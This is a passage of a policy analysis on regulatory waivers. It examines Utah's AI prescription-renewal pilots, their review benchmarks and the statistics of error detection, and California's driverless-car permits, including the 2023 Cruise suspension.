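Drone companies have not behaved this way. In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a general rule to replace its waivers for flights beyond the operator's sight, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). DroneUp, a drone developer, supported the overall approach after what it described as years of temporary waivers and exemptions. But the FAA made this proposal nine years after it introduced its main rule for small commercial drones, and the delay somewhat supports the fear that waivers let an agency put off reform.

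Biber and Ruhl wrote their study of permits partly as a reply to Epstein. They agree with him that the power to grant permits is vast and easy to abuse, but they think he caricatured how agencies use it. They recommend general permits to reduce many of the dangers he described, since such permits give officials fewer chances to bargain with each applicant.

### Conditions that no legislature passed

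Epstein complains that the FDA often persuades drug companies to accept conditions "found nowhere in the statutory scheme". These may limit how a company distributes or advertises a drug, or specify how it would recall the drug. In return, the agency waives other requirements or approves the drug early. Companies have a strong reason to agree, because bringing a new type of drug to market costs about $1.5 billion by Epstein's 2011 figure.

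Utah's officials describe much the same exchange as an advantage of their programme. They and Epstein agree that conditions can work as safety rules even when no legislature has voted for them, but disagree about whether officials should make rules this way. Epstein thinks this frees officials from the limits a published law would place on them, while Utah's officials value the freedom to write terms that suit one product.

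Epstein explains that courts require a condition to be relevant to the application. An agency can make a factory install a larger filter in return for an environmental permit, but cannot make it donate to a wilderness fund. He thinks this limit protects companies only a little, because so few dare to sue.

Critics also say that rules accumulate because officials rarely revisit them. The R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act* cites a 2017 Deloitte survey, which found that 68 percent of US federal regulations had never been updated and another 17 percent had been updated only once. Some of these rules fit new products badly. According to Lawfare, the Foundation for American Innovation has pointed out that transport regulations often assume a human operator.

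But the Deloitte figures cover federal regulations in general, and the conditions on a waiver normally end when the waiver does. An old rule may still be a good one. The figures are better evidence that companies need some way around outdated rules. The R Street Institute uses them to support the SANDBOX Act, which would let a White House office waive federal rules for AI companies. Conditions would pile up if officials copied them from one agreement to the next, or wrote them into law, without checking whether they had prevented any harm.

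Thierer proposes making every new technology rule expire after 18 months to two years unless lawmakers renew it. He would also reopen existing technology rules and repeal those nobody can justify. His proposal would clear away useless conditions, but useful ones would also lapse whenever a legislature was too busy or divided to renew them.

### Who can afford to ask

Applying for permission costs a small company proportionally more than a large one. If the lawyers, paperwork and monitoring for a waiver cost $200,000, that is 0.1 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $200 million and 20 percent for one that takes in $1 million. In his testimony, Thierer quoted the remark that "paperwork favors the powerful".

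Epstein illustrates the problem with the 2010 US health care law, which capped the share of premiums that insurers could spend on administration. Some very basic plans could not meet the cap. By early March 2011, the government had granted 1,040 one-year waivers to organisations offering such plans, including Pepsico, Foot Locker and many local branches of the Teamsters union. Epstein asked what would happen to employers without the resources or political connections to get a waiver. He did not name an employer that had failed to get one, and the large number granted suggests that they were available to more than a privileged few.

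In other examples, the baseline rule itself stopped small companies. The Pioneer Institute's *A Better Way to Regulate?* describes Alex Carter, who invested about $250,000 in a service that let drivers share the cost of car repairs. Utah regulators decided it was too much like insurance and shut it down, and Carter could not afford lawyers to fight them. Testimony to Congress's Joint Economic Committee describes a similar case, Flytenow, a website where private pilots offered to share flights. The FAA relied on 30-year-old guidance to treat those pilots as commercial carriers, although they could still advertise on a physical noticeboard. A cheap, quick waiver might have saved both businesses, so these cases are stronger evidence against strict baseline rules than against conditions.

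SAFE's *"From Waivers to Scale" Report Calls for Modern Rules* describes the FAA's waiver process for drone operators as slow, expensive and inconsistent. But the Pilot Institute, which trains drone pilots, warned the FAA that the general rule it proposed to replace waivers could shut out thousands of current operators and favour well-funded companies, according to DroneXL (2025). In the EU, small firms can use the AI sandboxes for free, but The Regulatory Review reports doubts about whether they have the legal expertise to apply and to cope with the supervision that follows.

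People who favour light regulation disagree about waivers. The Libertas Institute, a free-market group, considers the FAA's drone waivers a success that other agencies could learn from. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz's AI Policy Framework*, the chip designer Arm welcomed the SANDBOX Act's waiver process as a source of clarity and predictability. But Nabil (2025), in *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act*, objects that the bill's waivers could last up to twelve years and entrench a few well-connected firms. He would limit most tests to one or two years and then extend any successful reform to all similar firms.

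Knight and Mitchell point to an Australian scheme that avoids much of the bargaining. Any financial technology firm that meets published consumer protection criteria can test its product without a licence, and the regulator does not choose among applicants. The criteria still work as safety rules, but a small company can read them and comply without negotiating.

### The cost of delay

Thierer illustrates the harm that waiting for regulators can do with Free World Dialup, an early internet telephone service. Its lawyers asked US regulators to confirm that telephone rules did not apply to it, and the answer took 18 months. Meanwhile, Skype launched abroad without asking. Free World Dialup eventually closed. The wait hurt the company badly, but its potential customers could use Skype, so the public lost much less.

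The public loses more when a delayed product would have saved lives. Thierer noted in 2016 that more than 30,000 people a year died on American roads and that over 90 percent of crashes were thought to be caused mainly by driver error. He quoted an estimate that automated driving could prevent nearly 300,000 deaths in a decade. That is almost every road death, so driverless cars would need to be extremely safe and already have replaced nearly all human drivers.

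Delaying one early permit leads to far fewer deaths. Suppose a company wants to run 1,000 driverless cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year. At the rate of 1.11 deaths per 100 million miles that Mercatus researchers cited for American roads in 2015, ordinary traffic covering the same distance would involve about one death every two years, so even perfect cars would save no more than that at first. The loss of life becomes large if a year's delay at the start also postpones widespread use by a year, because the public loses a year of the benefits of a mature technology. Whether it does depends on what else is holding the technology back.

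In *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, the Mercatus researchers Dourado, Hagemann and Thierer (2015) used that death rate to criticise the FAA's first proposed rules for small commercial drones. They objected that the agency had considered the danger of drones dropping parcels but not the road deaths that drone deliveries might prevent. It had also ignored the benefits of night flights, such as finding missing people with thermal cameras. The criticism of the FAA's method is sound, because an agency that counts only the harm from granting permission will refuse it too often.

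Their evidence that drones might be safer was much weaker. They noted that nobody had reported a death from a parcel dropped by a drone, but drones had delivered very few parcels by then. Drones would have to fly about 270 million miles without a death before anyone could be 95 percent confident that their death rate per mile was below the road rate. Even that would not show that drones were safer per parcel, since one van carries many parcels on a single trip.

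Delay can also deprive regulators of information. Amazon warned the FAA that it would move more of its drone research abroad if it could not soon test outdoors in the United States. Amazon had an obvious interest in making this threat, but a regulator cannot learn from a trial that a company has moved to another country.

### Liability in place of permission

Thierer and his Mercatus colleagues would let most products launch, then rely on the courts to deal with any harm. A person hit by a falling drone could sue its operator for negligence, and a passenger injured by a driverless car could sue the manufacturer over a defective design or a failure to warn. Judges would develop the rules case by case, as they did for earlier products. Thierer would also leave states free to use their general laws, including those against fraud, against harmful uses of AI. Regulators could still recall a product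 after finding a defect.

He would relax the rules for existing businesses too, so that newcomers did not gain an unfair advantage. In the state with a licensing law for elevator inspectors, that would mean letting anyone certify elevators, with or without software, and making them pay if a faulty elevator they had certified hurt someone.

The usual reply is that liability comes too late. Johnston explains in an article on environmental permits that regulators justify them as a way to prevent harm that is irreversible or that money cannot make good. Thierer's side can answer that the prospect of a lawsuit makes companies careful before anyone is hurt. This deterrent works best when the company has money to lose. A start-up with $2 million in assets can lose no more than that, whether it injures one person or a hundred. Liability therefore has the least control over the small companies that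 suffer most from permits. The state could require them to carry insurance, but that requirement would be another condition.

Some people who would bear the risk do not want to rely on compensation. Flying's *Pilots Express Concerns With Part 108 Drone Proposal* reports that pilots' organisations strongly oppose the FAA's proposed general rule for drones. They object that the rule would give drones right of way over crewed aircraft in some airspace, and that drones are not good enough at detecting and avoiding other aircraft.

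Liability also produces too little information to show whether a product is safer than what it replaces. To compare driverless cars with human drivers, researchers need to know how many miles the cars covered and how many crashes they had, including minor ones. Lawsuits reveal some serious injuries but little about the trips that went well, and many end in private settlements. Companies may publish their data voluntarily, but those with bad records have little reason to. A recall also depends on someone noticing the defect and telling the regulator.

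This is a serious problem for the cost-of-delay argument, which assumes the new product is safer. Thierer includes transparency among the measures he prefers to licences and permits, although he mainly has in mind education, labelling and voluntary standards. A law could go further and require every company to report its crashes and mileage from launch, without making any wait for approval.

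## Are Utah's AI prescription pilots as strict as the rules they waive?

In Utah, a licensed clinician normally has to authorise a prescription renewal. Under the agreement that Doctronic signed with the state's AI office in October 2025, its software questions patients and decides whether to renew their medicine. Four more companies now have agreements. Legion Health and August AI also renew prescriptions, Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments, and Expect Fitness provides pelvic floor therapy. August AI, Nolla Health and Expect Fitness joined in October 2026, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

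While a doctor checks every renewal, Doctronic's pilot is roughly as strict as the rule it replaces. It becomes looser once that checking stops, so it matters a lot how the state decides that the software is ready. Doctronic's agreement left that decision almost entirely to the office's judgement, but later agreements set numerical benchmarks.

### The rules the state agreed not to enforce

The licensing division let the software authorise renewals without a licence and also agreed not to enforce several telehealth rules. A telehealth provider in Utah normally has to document the patient's history and symptoms, know where to refer a patient who needs other care, and keep medical records that the patient can obtain. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement, Doctronic satisfies the first two duties by following the steps in its own application and is exempt from the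 third.

Doctronic must still log each step of the software's decisions, so the state could reconstruct a case that went wrong. But a patient who changes doctors cannot use the telehealth law to get a record of what the software asked and why it renewed the drug.

Under the contract's October 2025 terms, a doctor would not risk a licence merely for being named on a renewal that the software got wrong. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* is more reassuring, saying that licensed professionals are responsible for what each tool does and that the licensing standards that apply to them are "untouched".

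Before discussing a renewal, the software must tell patients that they are dealing with AI, how the company will use their data and how to complain to the state. Doctronic must also cover any claims against the office or the division that arise from its work. The agreement leaves patients' right to sue intact, but Doctronic still tried to weaken that right through its terms of service, as the office later discovered.

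### What happens before a renewal

Under Doctronic's safety protocol, a patient first proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software compares the details with Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, and passes the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose.

The software then asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether the patient has had side effects, allergies, new illnesses or the appropriate lab tests. It also checks for interactions with the patient's other medicines. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it can renew the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose, and after a limited number of renewals the patient has to see a clinician. Pharmacists can tell that a renewal came from AI and refer it to a doctor, and patients can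 ask for a doctor at any point.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) points out that clinicians often approve renewals from a queue, with little review of the individual patient. The software probably asks more questions than a clinician working this way. But the law makes a trained person accountable for each renewal, and the agreement relaxes that requirement.

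Doctronic may renew only drugs on a list attached to the agreement. The list, which originally had 192 entries, excludes controlled substances, and many of the drugs on it, such as cetirizine for allergies, carry little risk. But the original list also included apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots and can cause dangerous bleeding, and flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms.

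### Three review phases without a pass mark

The agreement divides the pilot into three review phases. For the first 250 patients, physicians review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the software sends renewals straight to the pharmacy and physicians review every decision afterwards. In the third phase, physicians review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. This phase also includes a quarterly analysis of cases the software passed to a doctor and a yearly review of the whole system.

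Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will check only 10 percent of cases in the second phase. Both the agreement and the Utah Department of Commerce's letter to the medical board contradict this. In the letter, officials described clinician review soon after each prescription.

Sources also disagree about how to count the 250 cases. In *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, the law firm Dinsmore describes a physician reviewing the first 250 renewals of each drug class, but the signed agreement counts the first 250 patients across the whole system. The state later amended the agreement. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the pilot would previously have advanced after 250 prescriptions in total, but each medication group now advances separately after its own 250 prescriptions. Dinsmore's description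 therefore resembles the amended rule.

The amendment makes the first phase much stricter. Previously, the requirement of 250 patients, spread over 192 drugs, came to little more than one patient per drug. The software could have left the first phase after renewing mostly allergy and cholesterol pills, with hardly any evidence of how it handled blood thinners. If the new medication groups follow the nine classes in the drug list, physicians will check at least 2,250 prescriptions before all the groups have left the first phase. Even then, aspirin is in the same class as apixaban, so many easy aspirin renewals could help a much riskier drug leave the first phase.

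The amendment still concerns how many cases physicians check, not how well the software must perform. The agreement lists measures for the first phase, including how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no pass mark for any of them. An outsider could not tell from it whether a rate of 85 percent was a success or a failure. Some of the measures are also poor guides to safety. The share of requests the software approves would rise if it became careless, and patients may be very satisfied with a renewal they should not have received.

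The office must approve each move to the second phase, so it can hold the software back if the results are poor. It also has wide freedom to change the terms. Its director can amend Doctronic's protocol in writing after consulting the licensing division, and the company's duties apply "unless the Office determines otherwise in writing". If Doctronic fails to meet a duty, the office may ask for fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem. The agreement ends if the office finds the plan inadequate.

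### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

The 11 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board who asked for the pilot's suspension in April 2026 argued that a refill is more than a clerical task. They said a clinician who renews a drug should check that it still works, look for side effects and new interactions, and consider whether to adjust the dose. They warned that patients who keep refilling without this assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

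Officials refused the next day. They reminded the members that the board is only advisory and told them that such letters should come out of public meetings.

The state had a good reason for refusing, which was that a physician was still approving every renewal, but that reason covers only the first phase. The board's objection is stronger for the later phases, when patients will receive renewals that no physician has seen. It also has some force in the first phase, because the reviewing physician works mainly from information that the software collected. A critic quoted by Drug Topics (2026) observed that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but the software cannot. A physician reading the software's notes cannot measure it either.

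The dispute changed how the state reviews these projects. The board now has an AI working group that meets regularly with the office and comments on proposals before the state approves them. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, Utah officials asked for help evaluating about 40 new proposals. Boyd told Fierce Healthcare that the office did not want any sense of "infighting".

The board gained influence over future pilots but not the power to veto them. Other doctors remained worried. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and students, urged the board to push for strong safeguards.

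### Health records, riskier drugs and a malpractice disclaimer

The office responded to some of the criticism in its memorandum of 6 May 2026. The main question was whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's electronic health record. Surescripts can show that a patient has been collecting a drug, but it does not reliably show that the patient's kidneys have begun to fail or that a hospital stopped the drug last month. A full health record may show both.

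The office considered three options and recommended the second. The first and strictest would let Doctronic renew a drug only if it had retrieved the patient's record or the patient had agreed to a free telehealth appointment. The second would require Doctronic to recommend one of these steps on the patient's first or second visit, but the patient could decline both and give a reason. The third would leave the terms unchanged.

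The office worried that a strict requirement would exclude the people the pilot could help most. It cited an estimate that 22.1 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so they may have no useful record to retrieve. The office also argued that Doctronic should not have to meet a higher standard than other providers. Telehealth companies often renew prescriptions without seeing earlier records, and a Utah pharmacist can give an emergency refill for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed without the prescriber's permission.

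These comparisons are weaker than they look, as the office partly conceded. A pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may know the patient's history, while Doctronic's patients exchange text messages with software. The office also accepted that long-term records matter most in managing chronic disease, which is what the pilot does.

The office justified the softer option partly by saying that the drug list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But in the same memorandum, it asked for current laboratory results before renewals of the clot-preventing drugs apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, and for a recent blood test for patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. All four were on the list, which undermines the argument that the list had already dealt with the drugs for which records matter most.

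For riskier drugs, the office also proposed that Doctronic remove flecainide and other drugs that control heart rhythm. Before each refill of a clot-preventing drug, the software would have to ask about bleeding, neurological symptoms, interacting painkillers and planned surgery, and send the case to a physician if there was any warning sign. Patients on these drugs would see a physician after about 90 days and have a physician's review twice a year after that. The software would not be allowed to renew short courses of steroids by itself, and patients taking prednisone long term would have to see a physician at 60 days and every quarter afterwards.

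The office also found that Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". They also denied any doctor–patient relationship and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At the $4 per renewal that Dinsmore reports, a patient would need more than 50 renewals in six months to raise the cap above $200. The state had told patients that they kept all their legal remedies, but a court might have had to decide whether the terms took most of them away. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause, removing the denial of a doctor–patient relationship for AI renewals, and lifting the cap for claims over renewals.

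The state adopted at least some of these proposals. Doctronic's list no longer includes flecainide, the only drug it had listed under "arrhythmia". The state also removed butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, which the memorandum had not mentioned. Companies in the programme must now carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves, and their terms may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. The agreement Doctronic signed in October 2025 has no insurance clause.

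The state's slides for the medical board also list "improved" health-record requirements and a clarified process for certain drugs. They do not show which option the state chose. The office's list of changes to Doctronic's contract includes only the new 250-case rule and the two removed drugs, so it is unclear whether the bleeding questions, laboratory tests and extra physician visits became binding terms.

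### The first results

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases. The first reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations and wanted more information about the rest, which then went to a second physician. In 97 percent of cases, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate, according to Fierce Healthcare.

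At those rates, the software would recommend about 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests. The first physician would question about 65 of them. The second would agree with the software on about 43 of those, and neither physician would accept the remaining 22.

According to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*, the software passed the other 28 percent of requests to a physician for reasons such as complications or the need for new lab work. Physicians agreed with the referral in 69 percent of these cases and thought it too cautious in the rest. This is mildly reassuring, because an unnecessary referral usually wastes time rather than injuring someone, as an unsafe renewal can.

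The 97 percent figure makes the software look better than it should. The second physician reviewed only the renewals the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. Rechecking the accepted renewals might have led to more objections. Both physicians also relied on information the software had gathered. If the software had failed to ask about a symptom, they might have approved an unsafe renewal, which would have counted as agreement.

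The reviewers worked for Doctronic, which stood to benefit if they agreed with its software. They still questioned 9 percent of the software's recommendations, but outside reviewers might have questioned more. The office has since started an independent review.

The number of cases was also small. If physicians had reviewed 200 recommended renewals, for instance, a first-review rate of 91 percent would be compatible with a true rate from about 86 to 94 percent.

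Information about actual harm is also limited. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy knew of no serious safety incident, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had analysed the disagreements between its software and its clinicians and rated none of them above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found possible weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards protected typical users fairly well. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because most of them would be measured in later phases.

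Doctronic may also change the software in response to these results. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after learning where the software had been too cautious. That could help patients, but each adjustment makes the earlier reviews less informative about the software in use. The agreement does not require Doctronic to restart the first phase after it changes the software.

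### Stricter numbers for Legion and Nolla

Unlike Doctronic's agreement, Legion's sets pass marks. Physicians must agree with the software on more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests before it can move to the next phase. They then review the next 1,000 requests after the fact and must agree on more than 99 percent of them, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Legion can therefore have at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second.

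Nolla's software goes further than the others because it diagnoses acne and writes the first prescription. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports a starting price of $4.99 a month. At first, two independent Utah physicians must approve each prescription. To move past this stage, Nolla needs an agreement rate of at least 95 percent over hundreds of cases, and the software must never have missed a "hard stop", a warning sign that requires it to block the case or hand it to a person.

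| Pilot | Review before the prescription goes out | Requirement for the next phase | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Originally the first 250 patients; now 250 prescriptions in each medication group | Office approval, with no agreement rate in the signed contract | Every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, then 5 to 10 percent a month |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Agreement above 98 percent | Next 1,000 requests, with agreement above 99 percent, then a monthly random sample |
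| Nolla | Every prescription, by two physicians | Agreement of at least 95 percent over hundreds of cases and no missed hard stops | Weekly review, then at least 10 percent a month |

Doctronic's early results would have failed Legion's first test, which allows four disagreements in 250 recommended renewals. At 91 percent agreement, physicians would disagree with about 22. Even at the higher figure of 97 percent, they would disagree with seven or eight.

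The comparison is not entirely fair, because Legion has an easier group of patients. They must be stable, under a psychiatrist's care and free of psychiatric hospital stays in the past year, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. Legion also handles a much narrower range of drugs, and the state may count disagreements differently in the two pilots. But the gap suggests that Doctronic's contract needed a pass mark.

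Nolla's 95 percent requirement would allow 12 disagreements in 250 cases, which looks lenient for software that makes diagnoses. It may be tougher in practice if both physicians must agree with the software, but the state does not specify this in its published description. If each physician independently agrees with the software 97.5 percent of the time, both will agree in only about 95 percent of cases. Nolla can prescribe only low-risk creams and gels to adults with milder acne, and cannot treat patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding, so a mistake would normally do less harm than one with a blood thinner.

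The newer agreements are stricter in other ways. Nolla and Expect Fitness must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the software then goes back to full physician review. Doctronic must also report adverse events, but its signed agreement sets no deadline. This supports the view that a regulator can learn from one pilot to write better terms for the next. But the state has also used the stricter terms to permit riskier work, so patients may not be safer overall.

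Requiring a very high agreement rate can weaken the review of the software. Officials told the medical board that clinicians had agreed with Doctronic's software about as often as they agreed with each other. If two careful physicians would disagree about a few percent of Legion's cases, requiring more than 98 percent agreement means the software must match one physician more closely than another physician would. Reviewers could help it pass by raising fewer objections. Outsiders could find out whether this was happening by rechecking a random sample of the approved cases.

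### What 250 cases can reveal

Legion's first benchmark is good at detecting frequent disagreement between physicians and the software. If physicians would agree with the software 97 percent of the time in the long run, it has only about a 13 percent chance of passing, compared with about 89 percent if they would agree 99 percent of the time.

It is much worse at detecting rare but serious errors. Suppose physicians review 250 cases and find no serious errors. If the true error rate were 1.2 percent, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of this result (0.988 multiplied by itself 250 times). So at the usual 95 percent confidence level, the result cannot rule out a rate of about 1.2 percent, or 12 serious errors in every 1,000 renewals.

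If the software makes a serious error once in 1,000 renewals, it has about a 78 percent chance (0.999^250) of finishing the first phase's 250 cases without one. If it then handled 100,000 renewals a year, about 100 would contain serious errors.

The second phase lowers the chance of seeing no error to about 29 percent over 1,250 cases, but by then patients may have received the wrong drug before a physician notices. Doctronic's new rule about medication groups also adds cases, but an error that affects only one group still has to show up in that group's 250 cases.

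Monthly sampling in the third phase can also miss errors. If the software makes 10 serious errors among 10,000 renewals in a month, a 5 percent random sample will miss all 10 about 60 percent of the time, and a 10 percent sample about 35 percent of the time. Complaints and reports of harm may uncover some of the errors that sampling misses, but patients do not always connect a later illness with a renewal.

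All of these calculations assume that the reviewing physician recognises every serious error in the cases reviewed, so the real chances of detection are probably lower.

None of this shows that the software is more dangerous than ordinary care. Clinicians make mistakes too, and some patients are harmed because they cannot renew a drug in time. The office cited an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 U.S. deaths a year. To compare the software with ordinary care, the state would need to know how often ordinary renewals involve serious errors. The office acknowledged that precise national data on how closely clinicians review renewals are scarce.

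### Audits, federal law and the end of the first year

Because the company's own physicians do most of the checking, the audits Utah law requires matter a great deal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy promises to verify the key safety figures, but the first published results came from Doctronic's own reviewers. Independent firms and academic health organisations are now due to examine decision logs and test the safeguards in the newer acne and physical therapy pilots.

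Under H.B. 320, the 2026 law that amended the programme, each agreement must still specify limits on use, safeguards, consumer disclosures and the reporting that the office will audit. The required terms do not include an agreement rate or a minimum number of reviewed cases, so the office and the licensing division set those benchmarks with each company. None of the laws that the office lists as ones it supported sets general safety rules for AI prescribing, so Legion's 98 percent benchmark does not bind later companies.

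Utah cannot waive federal law, and Doctronic's agreement leaves the company subject to it. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that federal law technically does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. If the agency keeps to this position, Utah's contracts will in practice contain most of the safety rules written specifically for this software. The agency could also reverse it, which would put the pilots at risk whatever the state had agreed.

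Doctronic's first year ended in October 2026. On 25 November, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said it still had to decide whether Doctronic could continue, and it does not appear to have announced a decision by early December. If the agreement lapsed, the licensing division could again enforce the ordinary rules against the software. Doctronic owed the office a final report within 30 days of the end date, including any harm to users, complaints and lawsuits. The office owed the legislature its annual report before 30 November, but no 2026 report appears to be public yet.

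## Does California enforce the conditions on driverless vehicle permits?

California has issued permits for self-driving vehicles since 2014, so it offers far more evidence about enforcement than Utah's young AI programme. In October 2023, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the permits of the robotaxi company Cruise, three weeks after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. But the DMV has rarely taken formal action, and until April 2026 it had no formal penalty milder than suspension.

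The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* bans anyone from operating a vehicle in autonomous mode on public roads except as the state's permit rules allow. A company that loses its permit therefore has to stop.

### Three permits and a second regulator

The DMV's first permit lets a company test vehicles with a trained driver behind the wheel. The second lets it test with nobody in the driver's seat, and the third, the deployment permit, lets it run a commercial service. Thirty-six companies held the first permit in June 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators. Only six had ever received the driverless testing permit, and three had received a deployment permit for vehicles without a human driver.

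| DMV permit | Who drives | Can the company charge customers? | Test miles a car needs first (since April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | The software, with a test driver ready to take over | No | None on public roads |
| Driverless testing | The software, with remote staff in support | No | 50,000 with a test driver |
| Deployment | The software | Yes, but paid rides need a second agency's permit | Another 50,000 without a driver |

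The second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, regulates ride-hailing companies and issues its own permits for carrying passengers in self-driving cars. A company can offer free rides with a pilot permit and charge fares with a deployment permit, but it must first hold the matching DMV permit. The commission also requires a passenger safety plan and regular data on trips. The DMV's 2026 rules did not change these requirements, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

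Many of the California DMV's conditions deal with what happens when the software fails. The last draft of the new testing rules, *Modified Regulatory Text Article 3.7 Express Terms* (2026), requires a company that wants to test to show that it can pay $5 million in damages. This partly solves the problem of start-ups that may be too poor to compensate the people they injure.

To deploy, a company must describe where and when its vehicles can drive safely, including the types of road and weather. Engineers call this the operational design domain. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the company to certify that the vehicle cannot drive itself outside that domain. The company must also tell local authorities which roads it will use and at what times.

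A driverless vehicle must have a communication link to remote staff, with a backup network, and its passengers must be able to talk to those staff. The company must give police and firefighters a plan for dealing with the vehicle in an emergency. The vehicle must record sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep the recording for three years.

Most of these conditions are specific enough for an outsider to recognise a breach. But the company itself certifies, under penalty of perjury, that it meets them, and the rules do not require the DMV to test the vehicle. The DMV therefore has to rely heavily on the company's honesty, which was the central issue in the Cruise case.

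### The crash of 2 October 2023

In August 2023, the Public Utilities Commission let Cruise, which belonged to General Motors (GM), charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency workers, frozen at intersections and collided with a fire engine. The DMV persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. The cut was voluntary, but Cruise knew the DMV could suspend its permit if it refused.

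On the night of 2 October, a human driver struck a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw the pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car with nobody inside, which braked hard but ran the person over and stopped. The car then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath. Transport Topics reported that it travelled another 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* for the driverless testing permit, the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not mention that it had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency, which Transport Topics identified as the federal road safety regulator. The DMV then asked for the full footage and received it on 13 October.

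Cruise disputed this account. A spokesperson told CalMatters (2023) that the company had shown the DMV the complete video several times at the meeting. The California Highway Patrol supported the DMV's version. Cruise hired a law firm to investigate, and the firm later concluded that staff had meant to play the whole video, but that poor internet connections had probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. The firm also found that Cruise's staff had not told officials about the dragging, because they expected the video to show it.

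The law firm's report makes it less likely that Cruise deliberately shortened the video it showed officials. That does not help Cruise much, because whatever the officials saw, Cruise's staff knew that the car had dragged someone and did not tell them.

On 24 October, the California DMV immediately suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave no end date. Cruise could still test with a safety driver (Hull and Welch, 2023, *California suspends Cruise self-driving cars from operating in the state*).

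The DMV acted mainly because it thought Cruise's cars might be unable to respond safely when a pedestrian was involved, and because it found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It explained in its order that Cruise's omission had made it harder to evaluate the cars effectively and in time.

The second reason was easier to prove. The DMV's rules allowed an immediate suspension for misrepresenting safety information, so it did not have to show that Cruise's cars were more dangerous than ordinary traffic. It could not have shown that from one crash, which a human driver had started. A violation of a condition that only required the cars to be safe would have been much easier to dispute.

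The DMV suspended Cruise fairly quickly, 11 days after receiving the full video. But it had already gone up to ten days without that video while Cruise kept running driverless cars. It might have waited much longer if the federal agency had not told it about the dragging. The permit gave the DMV the power to act but no independent way to find out what had happened.

### What the permit added to other law

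Four agencies eventually penalised Cruise over the crash or its handling of it.

| Agency | Action | What gave it the power |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Suspended both driverless permits in October 2023 | The conditions on its permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty in June 2024 | Its authority over companies with its passenger permits |
| US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | $1.5 million penalty in September 2024 | A federal order to report crashes |
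| US Department of Justice | $500,000 criminal fine in November 2024 | Federal law against false records |

The two federal penalties did not depend on California's permits. In any state, Cruise would have had to give NHTSA an accurate crash report, and giving a false one would have been a crime. Cruise also recalled the software in all 950 of its cars under federal law. The injured pedestrian could have sued even without a permit system.

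The permits gave regulators the added power to stop Cruise's service before any court or agency had finished investigating. That mattered far more to Cruise than the fines, which totaled about $2.1 million for a company backed by one of the world's largest carmakers. The DMV's suspension also ended Cruise's paid driverless service in San Francisco, because the commission's permit depended on the DMV's.

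Cruise never got its driverless permits back. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money it would take to expand in a competitive market. The suspension probably contributed a great deal to that decision, but GM might have given up an expensive business anyway.

The commission was less able to protect passengers and other road users. According to *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), San Francisco had asked the commission to impose safety requirements before letting the service expand. The commission approved the expansion less than two months before the crash. Cruise's critics could take their concerns to both regulators, but each agency could also treat part of the problem as the other's job.

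### Few formal penalties

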